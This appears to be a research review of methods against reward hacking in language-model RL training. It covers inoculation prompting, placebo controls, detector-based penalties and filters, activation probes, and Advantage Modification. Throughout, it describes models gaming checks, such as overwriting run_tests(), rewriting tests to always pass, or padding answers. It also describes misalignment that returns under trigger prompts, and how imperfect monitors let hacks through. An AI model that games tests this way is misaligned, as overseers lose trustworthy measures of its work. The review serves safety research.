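Anthropic uses inoculation prompts mainly against emergent misalignment rather than reward hacking itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that the method substantially reduced emergent misalignment in the company's production reinforcement learning. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has also reported using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An inoculation prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lists known hacks, explains that the training run is meant to find weaknesses in the environments, and asks the model to hack whenever it can. It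 calls hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

A model trained with inoculation prompts may hack constantly during training and still behave well elsewhere, if it has learned that hacking was acceptable in the training setting. Less emergent misalignment therefore doesn't show that the model hacks less, so a developer has to measure both.

*Countdown-Code* did measure hacking. Its training prompt included a sentence stating that the test would pass perfectly if the model made no errors. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of attempts with this sentence in the prompt and almost never after it was removed. The paper concludes that the hacking depended on the prompt, which makes this a case of conditional learning. But an unrelated sentence might have triggered hacking in the same way if it had been used in training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the sentence's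 meaning mattered.

### The rival explanation

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke argue that inoculation prompting works partly because of conditional learning. They distinguish two effects of training with a fixed prompt. The first is inoculation proper, in which the prompt's meaning singles out the unwanted trait. The second, which they call indiscriminate conditionalisation, is that the model ties everything it learns to the prompt, regardless of the prompt's meaning.

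They repeated seven experiments from the two original papers, with a wanted and an unwanted trait in each, and added two kinds of training prompt. Irrelevant prompts stated a random fact or gave the model an unrelated persona. Rephrased prompts worded the inoculation request in many ways, usually thousands, so that no fixed wording could become a cue. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence.

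| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Rephrasing restores traits | Inoculation also suppresses the wanted trait | Unwanted trait is strongest if training and test prompts match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong | Only without a prefix at test time |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong | Mostly no |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
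| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| School of Reward Hacks | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| MBPP | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Change My View | Moderate | Inconclusive | Moderate | Weak |

The experiment on pairs of styles gives the clearest support for conditional learning. A model was trained on about 10,000 answers that each showed two traits, such as being French and playful. Some irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed a trait, and the suppression grew with the amount of training data. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both the unwanted trait it named and the wanted one. Rephrasing the prompt brought back most of the wanted trait and only slightly raised the unwanted one.

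The results were different for Spanish and capitals. Irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait and even helped both carry over to ordinary conversation. The fixed inoculation prompts still suppressed both traits, and rephrasing those prompts restored both.

In the experiments on medical advice and insecure code, the wanted trait was the narrow fault in the data, and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment. An irrelevant chess player persona partly suppressed the misalignment but not the bad medical advice. With insecure code, one irrelevant prompt reduced misalignment significantly, while the inoculation prompt that described misalignment in general didn't work. Even training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" reduced misalignment.

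The Change My View experiment trained a model on persuasive but toxic Reddit replies. All types of prompt lowered toxicity, and inoculation prompts lowered it most on average. But Riché and Warncke could not reproduce the original starting scores. They measured a persuasion score of about 0.32 for the base model rather than about 0.08, so training lowered persuasion instead of raising it. Their MBPP runs also had problems and support no conclusion.

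When the habit of citing sources was added as another wanted trait, inoculation increased it with the medical and Reddit data, so inoculation doesn't always damage wanted traits. Riché and Warncke suggest that misalignment or toxicity might suppress citations, in which case removing it would help.

### School of Reward Hacks

School of Reward Hacks is a set of examples in which the user states a flawed grading rule and the answer exploits it. In one example, the user asks for a glossary of financial terms and says that a glossary with more terms will count as better. The answer pads the list with near-duplicates, such as "Asset" and "Financial Asset".

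This experiment is the closest of the seven to reward hacking in name, but Riché and Warncke wanted to keep the hacking, and they measured whether it carried over to ordinary conversations without a clear grading rule. The trait they wanted to suppress was emergent misalignment, so the result mostly concerns the spread of misalignment. It can't show that an irrelevant prompt would stop a model from learning to hack.

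Both inoculation prompts suppressed misalignment, but they also reduced the hacking that was meant to remain. Irrelevant prompts had a moderate effect. Training with Qwen's default system prompt also lowered misalignment substantially, although that prompt mentions neither hacking nor misalignment. Rephrasing the inoculation prompts removed most of their effect on misalignment.

Thousands of requests with the same meaning protected less well than a single fixed request, which suggests that much of the protection came from the fixed wording. But rephrasing may also weaken real inoculation, because the model has to learn what many different sentences have in common before any of them reliably elicits the trait. Riché and Warncke acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. They also trained only one model per setting, so some of the differences between prompts may be due to chance.

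They do not claim that conditional learning explains everything. In a few experiments, an irrelevant prompt worked as well as the inoculation prompts, but the choice of irrelevant prompt gave no control over which traits it suppressed. They conclude that when inoculation works well, the effect comes mainly from real inoculation, which acts more strongly on the unwanted trait.

### Prompts that leave nothing to learn

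Riché and Warncke raise the separate problem that a prompt asking for exactly what the training data contain can beat a placebo merely by leaving the model little to learn.

They suspect this of the prompts that directly requested bad medical advice, insecure code or reward hacking. One of the two successful prompts for School of Reward Hacks may therefore have worked by stopping training from having much effect. They have the same concern about an MBPP prompt from Wichers and colleagues that asks for solutions specific to the test case, because it often elicited the hack in their own models. The concern doesn't apply to Qwen2-7B, which produced no hacks with that prompt before training.

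An experiment in *Conditional misalignment* shows how little a model can learn from such data. Dubiński and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on its own answers under the same prompt. This alone would have had almost no effect, so they discarded every answer containing a word beginning with "a" to make the remaining answers differ from what the model would normally write.

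Grant and colleagues' measurements on evil answers are further from this extreme. Their evil prompts lowered the average loss per token before training from 3.703 to 3.358, or 9%, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.831. The average includes many words unrelated to evil, so it doesn't measure how much of the evil behaviour was left to learn. The better test is whether the prompt also blocks a harmless skill in the same data. If it does, the prompt has either left too little to learn or become a cue for everything the model learned.

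### Irrelevant prompts that did not protect

Grant and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts gave almost no protection. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers with one fixed prompt per run, and tried several prompts of each kind. Models trained with random sentences kept 97% of the undefended model's evil expression, and those trained with neutral instructions kept 95%. This is strong evidence that a fixed sentence doesn't protect a model just by being absent at test time. Prompts asking for sycophancy left 66% on average, but the scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0, so some prompts for another trait did protect the model.

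They then checked whether this result depended on their training settings, using evil answers written in capital letters. They varied the length of training, the number of prompts, and whether the loss covered the whole conversation or only the answer, and they also tried the settings from Tan and colleagues. In all cases, the models trained with neutral instructions or random facts kept at least 92% of the evil expression.

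But the prompts that did work were far from selective. The table shows how much of each trait remained after three epochs (passes through the data) in Grant and colleagues' own settings, and after one epoch in Tan and colleagues' settings.

| Training prompt | Evil left, Grant settings | Capitals left, Grant settings | Evil left, Tan settings | Capitals left, Tan settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request for evil | 2% | 2% | 10% | 39% |
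| Three requests for evil, used in turn at random | 35% | 51% | – | – |
| One request for capitals | 18% | 2% | 79% | 1% |
| One neutral instruction | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| One random fact | 96% | 101% | 100% | 101% |

A request for capitals, with no mention of evil, removed 82% of the evil expression under Grant and colleagues' training settings but only 21% under Tan and colleagues' settings. So a relevant prompt can become a cue for everything in the data, and the training settings strongly influence how much the model ties to that cue.

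Two other results point to the same partial dependence on context. With three evil inoculation prompts, evil expression was 31.6 when the test used the same system prompt as training and 1.2 with Qwen's default system prompt, a much larger drop than in the undefended model. Evil expression also rose with the number of inoculation prompts, from 1.7 with one to 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten.

Grant and colleagues found that single prompts left an average sycophancy score of 5.6, while sets of three, four and five prompts left 41.1, 52.6 and 79.5. They checked whether the extra prompts were simply weaker, but at the start of training the sets changed the gradient along the trait vector about as much as their individual prompts did. They suggest that protection depends on the model seeing the same prompt from step to step. We would expect this if the model gradually ties the trait to a fixed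 cue.

### What could reconcile the results

The two studies agree where their experiments are most alike. Grant and colleagues also trained a model on Spanish answers in capitals, with a fact about the speed of light as the irrelevant prompt. The Spanish score stayed at 96.6 and capitals at 97%. Riché and Warncke likewise found that irrelevant prompts did not suppress these traits. Both studies found that an inoculation prompt for one of the two traits could suppress both.

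Much of the disagreement may come from measuring different kinds of trait. Grant and colleagues measured evil in a model trained directly on evil answers. In the experiments on medical advice, insecure code and School of Reward Hacks, irrelevant prompts mainly suppressed emergent misalignment, which the training examples never showed directly. Riché and Warncke think it plausible that conditional learning weakens such indirect effects first. That would fit the chess player prompt, which reduced misalignment but left the bad medical advice intact.

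This does not explain the results for the pairs of styles, which the model learned directly. Grant and colleagues' scores were close to the maximum, which may partly explain the difference there, because a model could then tie a fair amount of its learning to a cue without a visible drop. In the simplified model above, an irrelevant prompt that leaves 97% of the undefended rate still has about 17% of the learning tied to it. Scores for French and playful answers had more room to fall because the data showed those traits less consistently. The model that wrote the data used French only about three quarters of the time when asked for both traits.

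A change of system prompt alone seems less likely to explain the difference. In Tan and colleagues' settings, the irrelevant text was the whole system prompt during training and the test used a different one, but evil expression still didn't fall.

The prompt's meaning may also affect how much of what the model learns becomes tied to it. Riché and Warncke suggest that inoculation quickly creates a link between a relevant prompt and the unwanted trait, after which training puts less pressure on the model to learn the trait in general. An irrelevant prompt starts without such a link. This would explain why random sentences barely protected Grant and colleagues' models while a request for capitals also suppressed evil. It would also mean that a prompt can outperform every placebo and still leave the unwanted behaviour tied to a cue.

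An experiment proposed in the discussion of Riché and Warncke's post would test part of this. It would train one model on a wanted trait and an unwanted trait, such as reward hacking, and measure emergent misalignment as an indirect effect. Inoculating against each trait in turn, and adding irrelevant prompts, would show whether the indirect effect is easier to suppress than the directly taught traits. The data should teach the unwanted traits only moderately well, to avoid a ceiling effect.

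### Bringing the cue back

Restoring the prompt at test time shows whether the behaviour is still there. Wichers and colleagues did this with models trained on coding hacks and found that inoculation had not made them less likely to hack on request. When asked for hacks again, the inoculated Qwen2 and Mixtral models complied about as often as models trained without inoculation, and an inoculated Qwen2.5-7B model hacked more than its uninoculated counterpart.

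In *Conditional misalignment*, harmless prompts also brought unwanted behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models seemed aligned without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when told, for example, to be maximally truth-seeking. The same prompts did not make the original model or one trained on secure code misaligned. Misalignment therefore remained after inoculation, but we can't tell whether inoculation created the new triggers because the comparison lacks a model trained on insecure code without the inoculation prompt.

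Another experiment includes that control. The training data contained 90 answers based on Hitler's biography among about 3,000 harmless examples, and the inoculation prompt was an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, uninoculated models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers, while seven of ten inoculated models did so in at most 1%. With the inoculation prompt restored, the inoculated models did so in nearly 100% of answers. They also did so at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters. The same prompts had no consistent effect on uninoculated models.

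However, the prompts that triggered the persona varied greatly. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models but produced the persona in 90% of answers from others. When Dubiński and colleagues used a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under very similar prompts.

Conditional misalignment may be weaker in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers. In the trivia experiment, with the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own answers and about 22% after training on Qwen3-32B's. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

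DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B became more misaligned under the cue when they were trained on answers they were less likely to produce. Recontextualisation might therefore strengthen a cue more than ordinary inoculation does, because it trains the model on answers written for another prompt. This prediction is based on supervised fine-tuning, and only a test in reinforcement learning could confirm it.

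### Showing wanted behaviour without the cue

If a model ties wanted behaviour to the inoculation prompt, training on examples of that behaviour under other prompts should help the model show it without the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested this with a method they call stratified inoculation prompting. They took a small set of clean examples, which showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and paired them with neutral prompts, unrelated statements and instructions against the unwanted trait. All other examples received the inoculation prompt.

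They tested six pairs of traits on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The clean examples made up 5% of the original data and, after repetition, 25% of training. The models kept more of the wanted behaviour than models trained with ordinary inoculation, and showed less of the unwanted behaviour under prompts that didn't ask for it.

Repeating the clean examples could alone have caused this improvement. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained other models on the same examples, repeated equally often, but with the inoculation prompt on every example. These models did better than those with ordinary inoculation but worse than those with the stratified method. They differed from the stratified models only in the prompts on the clean examples, so those prompts must account for the remaining gain. This is good evidence that ordinary inoculation had tied some of the wanted behaviour to its prompt.

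The inoculation prompt could still elicit the unwanted behaviour. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the examples under that prompt with clean ones, the behaviour under the prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. A substantial amount remained when half of the examples were replaced.

None of the six pairs involves reward hacking in reinforcement learning. A developer who applied the method there would also need to know which answers were free of hacks. Mistaking hacked answers for clean ones is harmful, because putting examples with the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts increased the trait substantially. Putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt by mistake did little harm.

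### Controls for inoculation prompts

A common comparison tests both the untreated and the inoculated model with the neutral prompt used to train the untreated model, so only that model is tested with its training prompt. Riché and Warncke recommend three independent prompts: one for training the baseline, one for training with the intervention and a third for testing both.

Let $H(a,b)$ be the hacking rate of a model trained with prompt $a$ and tested with prompt $b$. Write $N$ for the neutral prompt, $I$ for the inoculation prompt, $R$ for an irrelevant prompt and $Z$ for the third prompt. The full difference splits into three parts:

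$$H(N,N)-H(I,Z) = [H(N,N)-H(N,Z)] + [H(N,Z)-H(R,Z)] + [H(R,Z)-H(I,Z)].$$

Suppose the four hacking rates are 80% for $H(N,N)$, 70% for $H(N,Z)$, 55% for $H(R,Z)$ and 20% for $H(I,Z)$. Of the 60-point fall, 10 points come from testing with an unfamiliar prompt, 15 from replacing the neutral training prompt with an irrelevant one, and 35 from the content of the inoculation prompt. Without the third prompt and the irrelevant one, researchers could attribute all 60 points to inoculation.

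The irrelevant prompt, such as the request for Python 3, should match the inoculation prompt in length, position and grammatical form, and should not elicit hacks before training. A study needs several such prompts, because in Riché and Warncke's experiments one irrelevant prompt sometimes had an effect that others lacked. The third prompt should be worded differently from all the training prompts. An empty system prompt isn't always enough, since the special markers around it can also act as a cue.

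Rephrasing the inoculation prompts tests whether their protection depends on fixed wording. The researcher should rephrase the irrelevant prompts too. If the irrelevant prompts then lose their effect, a fixed sentence had been acting as a cue. If the inoculation prompts lose much more protection than the irrelevant ones, rephrasing has probably also interfered with inoculation itself.

Finally, the researcher should restore the inoculation prompt at test time and compare the result with a model $C$ trained without the loophole. The difference $H(I,I)-H(C,I)$ measures how much hacking on request comes from training on the loophole. A large difference with a low $H(I,Z)$ means that the model learned to hack but does so mainly when the cue is present. If both are low, the model may have learned very little, so the researcher should also measure its programming skill with the loophole closed.

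## Penalties and filters driven by a hack detector

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of each answer that a hack detector flags. A filter removes flagged answers from the update, so their rewards don't count towards the group's mean and standard deviation and have no effect on the weights.

With perfect labels, a penalty works by correcting the reward. In the LeetCode environment, passing the tests earns 3.0, and a penalty of the same size cuts a hack's reward from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as a wrong answer's. The training reward then matches the true reward, and the penalty's effect depends by construction on which answers the detector flags. Real detectors also flag some honest answers, and these false alarms can slow all learning.

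### The incentive that a detector creates

Suppose a detector labels hacks and non-hacks correctly with the same probability $a$, and the penalty for a flagged answer equals $R$, the reward for passing the tests. A hack avoids the penalty with probability $1-a$, so its average reward is $(1-a)R$. An honest success avoids it with probability $a$, so its average is $aR$. A wrong answer gets no reward and is falsely flagged with probability $1-a$, so its average is $-(1-a)R$. The table gives these averages for $R = 3$, leaving out the 0.5 for well-formed code.

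| Detector accuracy | Honest success | Hack | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

An honest success beats a hack by $(2a-1)R$, but an honest attempt often fails. If it succeeds with probability $q$, it earns $qR - (1-a)R$ on average, which beats a hack only if

$$q > 2(1-a).$$

Honest attempts therefore earn more reward than hacks only once the model solves more than 20% of problems with a 90% detector in place, or more than 60% with a 70% detector. Wong and colleagues make the same comparison for a 90% detector. Their models solved about 35% of the problems when hacking began to rise sharply. Including the 0.5, a hack then earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

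GRPO compares individual answers within a group, which makes hard problems a particular danger. If none of the honest attempts succeeds, a hack competes only with wrong answers, and it beats them by $2(1-a)R$. With a penalty of $R$, any imperfect detector leaves hacks ahead of failures. A penalty of size $P$ puts hacks behind them only if

$$P > \frac{R}{2a-1}.$$

For $R = 3$, the required penalty is 3.75 with a 90% detector and 7.5 with a 70% detector. With a 50% detector, no penalty is large enough.

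### Placebos for a penalty and a filter

At 50% accuracy, the detector's flags contain no information about hacking, so hacks and honest successes earn the same reward on average. A run with a 50% detector is therefore the natural placebo for a penalty.

Such a run still differs from one without a detector, because random penalties add noise to the rewards. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers passes the tests, honestly or not. Random flags at a rate $f$, with a penalty of $R$, raise the standard deviation of the rewards from $R\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ to $R\sqrt{p(1-p)+f(1-f)}$. GRPO divides by this number, so in a large group the average advantage of passing over failing shrinks by a factor of

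$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p)+f(1-f)}}.$$

If half the answers pass and the program flags half of all answers, the factor is 0.71. If only one answer in 16 passes, it is 0.44. Random penalties therefore weaken learning most when successes are rare, as the first hacks are.

The flag rate also matters when choosing a placebo. While hacks are rare, a 90% detector flags only about 10% of answers, which gives a factor of 0.63 in the second case instead of 0.44. A 50% detector is therefore too disruptive to serve as a placebo for a 90% detector. A better placebo penalises random answers at the same rate as the real detector. A researcher can record that rate at each step of the real run and repeat it in the placebo run.

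The placebo for a filter is random removal at the same rate, because removing answers weakens training even when they are chosen at random. If 10% of answers pass, a group of 16 has a 19% chance of containing only failures, from which GRPO learns nothing about the task. Randomly removing half the answers raises that chance to 43%. It also halves the number of rare hacks that reach the update, so training may take longer to find the loophole. Researchers who compared the filtered run only with an unfiltered one would wrongly attribute this delay to the detector's ability to identify hacks.

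### Degraded labels and a probe

*Steering RL Training* tested penalties and filters in the LeetCode environment, with three runs of 200 steps for each combination. With true labels, the hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with the filter. Models trained with either also solved more problems than the baseline trained without the loophole. Slower learning should have reduced the number of problems solved, so it is unlikely to explain these two results.

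The experimenters then flipped some of the true labels at random to simulate detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy. With the 90% penalty, one of the three runs hacked and the average hacking rate was 15%, so that run must have ended near 45% if the others stayed near zero. In that run, a few hacks went unpenalised at around step 50, which was enough to make hacking worthwhile on average. By step 100, hacks made up about 20% of answers and received the expected reward of 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an unflagged wrong answer. The post suggests raising the penalty to 4.0, which is slightly above the threshold of 3.75.

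The penalty with the 70% detector apparently suppressed hacking at least as well as the penalty with the 90% detector. The failed 90% run was the only penalty run with any detector that ended above 20% hacking. This is surprising, because a hack keeps three times as much of its reward under the 70% detector. False alarms may have slowed learning enough to hold back the hack. Coding performance fits this explanation. Runs with more accurate detectors solved more problems (the correlation was 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for filters), but accuracy had no significant relationship with hacking. If the less accurate detectors had worked only by identifying hacks, they should have allowed more hacking. With three runs per setting, though, chance could hide a relationship between accuracy and hacking.

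The best imperfect detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, trained on answers from models that had already learned to hack. Used as a penalty, it gave 0% hacking in all three runs, although its accuracy during training was only 80%. It did better than the 90% detector, but this is weak evidence that the probe was a better detector. If each run with the 90% detector had a one in three chance of hacking, three runs would still all be free of hacking 30% of the time.

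The probe's accuracy also depends almost entirely on its false alarms, because at most three of the 51,200 answers in each run were hacks. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that the probe flagged about one honest answer in five. It gives no useful information about how many hacks the probe would catch.

The post suggests that the probe may react to precursors of hacking, and the number of attempts gives this some support. At the rate before training, 0.09%, a run would contain about 46 hacks or attempted hacks. The runs with the probe penalty had at most three hacks and ten other attempts. Slower learning alone should have left the rate near its starting point. But ordinary practice at programming might also make such attempts rarer until the model learns the loophole. A run with random penalties on 20% of answers would show how much of the drop was due to the probe.

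### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

A language model acting as judge protected the model when used as a penalty, although its accuracy during training was only about 50%. That doesn't make it a placebo, because it still caught 85% to 95% of hacks. What matters is the difference between its recall $r$, the share of hacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate $f$, the share of honest answers it flags. A penalty of $P$ lowers the reward of a hack, relative to that of an honest success, by

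$$(r-f)P.$$

For a detector with accuracy $a$ and random errors, $r - f$ equals $2a-1$, which is zero at 50% accuracy. While hacks are rare, a judge with 50% accuracy flags about half of the honest answers. If its recall is 90%, $r - f$ is 0.4, the same as for a detector that is right 70% of the time on both kinds of answer. The model also lost much of its coding progress when trained with the judge, so the judge's protection against hacking could have come partly from the information in its flags and partly from slower learning.

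Wong and colleagues later tested the 50% detector alongside the 90% and 70% ones, in ten runs of 400 steps each. Hacking fell as the accuracy of the simulated detectors rose. If the detectors worked only by slowing learning in general, hacking should have been lowest with the 50% detector, which adds the most noise. The trend is therefore good evidence that the content of the flags matters. It doesn't show how much of any one detector's effect was generic, because the simulated detectors also flagged different numbers of answers.

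The table compares the simulated detectors with three real ones, measured on a fixed set of answers outside the training runs.

| Detector | Recall | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Simulated, 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Probe trained on general deception | 51% | 10% | 76% | 41 points |
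| Qwen3-235B as judge | 67% | 4% | 86% | 64 points |
| Probe trained on this loophole | 92% | about 6% | 94% | about 87 points |

The deception probe and the judge failed to stop most runs from hacking. The simulated 70% detector did at least as well as either, even though the judge looks much better in the table. A simulated detector's errors are random, so it misses every kind of hack equally often. Real detectors consistently miss certain kinds, and these made up a growing share of the hacks that survived training. The probe trained on this loophole did much better. Wong and colleagues repeated the three runs that had supplied its training data, this time with the probe in place, and none of them hacked. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs.

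These differences are further evidence for a specific mechanism. If penalties worked only by disturbing training, their effect would depend on how many answers the detector flagged, regardless of which ones it got wrong.

### Where false alarms may do the work

Some results from the same study are harder to attribute to the detector. Wong and colleagues varied the penalty size and the detector's threshold, then measured how large the penalties were relative to the other rewards over the first 20 steps. Larger relative penalties went with less hacking (correlation −0.65). But hacks are rare in the first 20 steps, so nearly all those penalties fell on honest answers, and the correlation is therefore between hacking and the amount of penalty given to honest answers. However, a lower threshold also catches more hacks later in training, and a larger penalty punishes each one more, which could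 explain the same result. Telling the two explanations apart would require random penalties of equal size.

In one run with a low threshold, the deception probe initially flagged about 60% of all answers, so its accuracy was only about 50%, and the model never started hacking. On the fixed set of answers, the probe's recall at this threshold was 88% and its false-alarm rate was 40%, so its flags were better than chance. But penalising 60% of answers at random would also have disrupted learning a great deal.

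A comparison with a random filter is most clearly needed in a second environment, where a model answers medical questions and earns partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The improved probe filter had a recall of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 48%, so it removed nearly half of the honest answers. Together with easier training questions, it lowered hacking by 22 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, and reduced performance by only about one point. The small drop in performance makes it unlikely that the filter severely slowed learning. But the experiment had no random filter, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction in hacking came from removing the answers that hacked, rather than from removing answers in general.

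In the abstract published with the ICML conference listing, Wong and colleagues report falls in hacking from between 70% and 100% to 0%. They are more cautious in the full paper, where they report that with some interventions hacking returned to its level before training, and that no method removed it completely without affecting performance.

A strong penalty can also lower the hacking rate by ruining the model. When the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended in empty, trivial or garbled answers. Once the penalty applies to nearly every real attempt, a worthless answer that escapes it gets the highest reward in its group. Wong and colleagues count these runs as failures.

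Even a filter with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. An answer counts as a hack only if its code fails the real tests, so the filter keeps correct solutions that also overwrite `run_tests()`. Those answers receive a reward of 3.5, and GRPO reinforces everything in them, including the overwriting. As overwriting becomes more common, the model also does it on problems it can't solve. The filter removes these hacks from the update but never makes them less likely. A penalty makes them less likely whenever an honest answer to the same problem succeeds, because the hack then scores below the group's mean.

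### Penalties in Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* tests penalties in an arithmetic game. The model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns two files, one with the puzzle and its solution and one with the test. It can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

The penalty experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. About 1.2% of these happened to be hacks. Reinforcement learning without a penalty then raised hacking to over 96%. With a penalty $p$ of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, an honest solution earned 1, a hack earned $1-p$ and a failure earned 0, apart from a small reward for correct formatting.

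All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and larger ones worked better, even though a penalised hack still earns more than a failure. In a group that contains only hacks and failures, the standard GRPO formula cancels the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a hack the same advantage whether it earns 0.75 or 0.25. A penalty below 1 therefore matters only if the group also contains an honest solution, so it depends on the model solving some problems honestly. With one honest solution, three hacks and four failures, a hack's advantage is 1.0 without a penalty, 0.83 with a penalty of 0.25 and 0.10 with a penalty of 0.75.

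The true reward recovered under the penalties and kept rising, which is evidence against reduced learning as the explanation for the drop in hacking. Two prompts that forbade tampering with the test suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but learning failed under both. The true reward fell to zero under the stricter prompt and settled near 40% under the milder one.

The largest penalties also reduced hacking on other coding problems, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. Most of the hacks on those benchmarks involved copying answers from the visible tests, a behaviour the penalty had never targeted. The model may have learned to avoid cheating more broadly, or it may have had less practice at cheating. The detector in these experiments was exact, since any hack requires changing a file. *Countdown-Code* reports no runs with noisy or random penalties.

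The best result came from removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. A related experiment is close to a placebo test of this filter because it changed the content of the data but not the amount. The experimenters fine-tuned smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three models, hacking rose most slowly with 5%. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19% with 5% hacks in the data and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger shares. In Llama-3.2-3B, hacking ended near 80% with all three shares, so the smallest share only delayed it.

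### Advantage Modification

A detector can give a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang propose Advantage Modification, which scores each answer by how far the model's activations lie along a "shortcut" direction. They derived the direction from pairs of sentences unrelated to code. In each pair, one sentence describes gaming a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other describes doing the work properly.

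If $h_i$ is the activation for answer $i$ and $d$ is the direction, the score is $s_i = h_i \cdot d$. The program standardises the scores within each group:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\,0.1)},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. It then lowers the reward of every answer with an above-average score, before GRPO calculates the advantages. The additive version subtracts $\alpha z_i$. The multiplicative version replaces the reward $r_i$ with

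$$r_i' = r_i\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big) \quad\text{if } z_i > 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Answers with average or lower scores keep their full reward.

Wu and Tang call this discounting, but at the strength they chose, $\alpha = 2$, it reverses the reward for every above-average score. The logistic function is above one half when $z$ is positive, so the multiplier $1 - 2\sigma(z)$ is negative. The table shows the effect on an answer that passes the tests and on one that fails them.

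| Score $z$ | Passing, $\alpha=1$ | Failing, $\alpha=1$ | Passing, $\alpha=2$ | Failing, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 3.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.66 | 0.24 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.13 | −1.62 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.06 | −2.67 | −0.38 |

At $\alpha = 1$, a hack with a score of 1 still earns more than any failed answer, so GRPO continues to reinforce it on hard problems. At $\alpha = 2$, it earns less than any failed answer, because a failed answer's reward never falls below −0.5, however high its score. This probably explains why hacking in Phi-4-mini was 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ but 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$. Stronger settings brought little further change.

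The next table gives the results after training with the loophole. The programming score is the share of LeetCode problems that the model solved when it couldn't change the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacking | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacking | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
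| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplicative version did best on both measures, and it also lowered hacking in Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1%. But its lead over the judge is modest, Wu and Tang chose $\alpha$ from the results on Phi-4-mini, and the tables don't report variation between runs. They say the judge did worse because it acts only at inference time, but a penalty on the training reward acts during training.

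They also trained the models without the loophole, to see whether the method damages ordinary learning. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of LeetCode problems with the multiplicative version and 15.2% without any intervention. Llama-3.2-3B solved 6.8% either way. This is surprising, because $z$ is relative to the group. Even in a group with no hacks, some answers, typically about half, have above-average scores, and at $\alpha = 2$ a correct, honest answer among them gets a negative reward. The similar accuracy suggests the damage is small, but the comparison includes no score from before training, so we can't tell how much the models learned and therefore how much they could have lost.

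### Where the score comes from

According to the method's description, the program takes the activation at "the prompt's last token". Read literally, this would leave the rewards unchanged. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at the end of the prompt can't depend on the answer that follows. All answers to one prompt would have the same score, and every $z_i$ would be zero.

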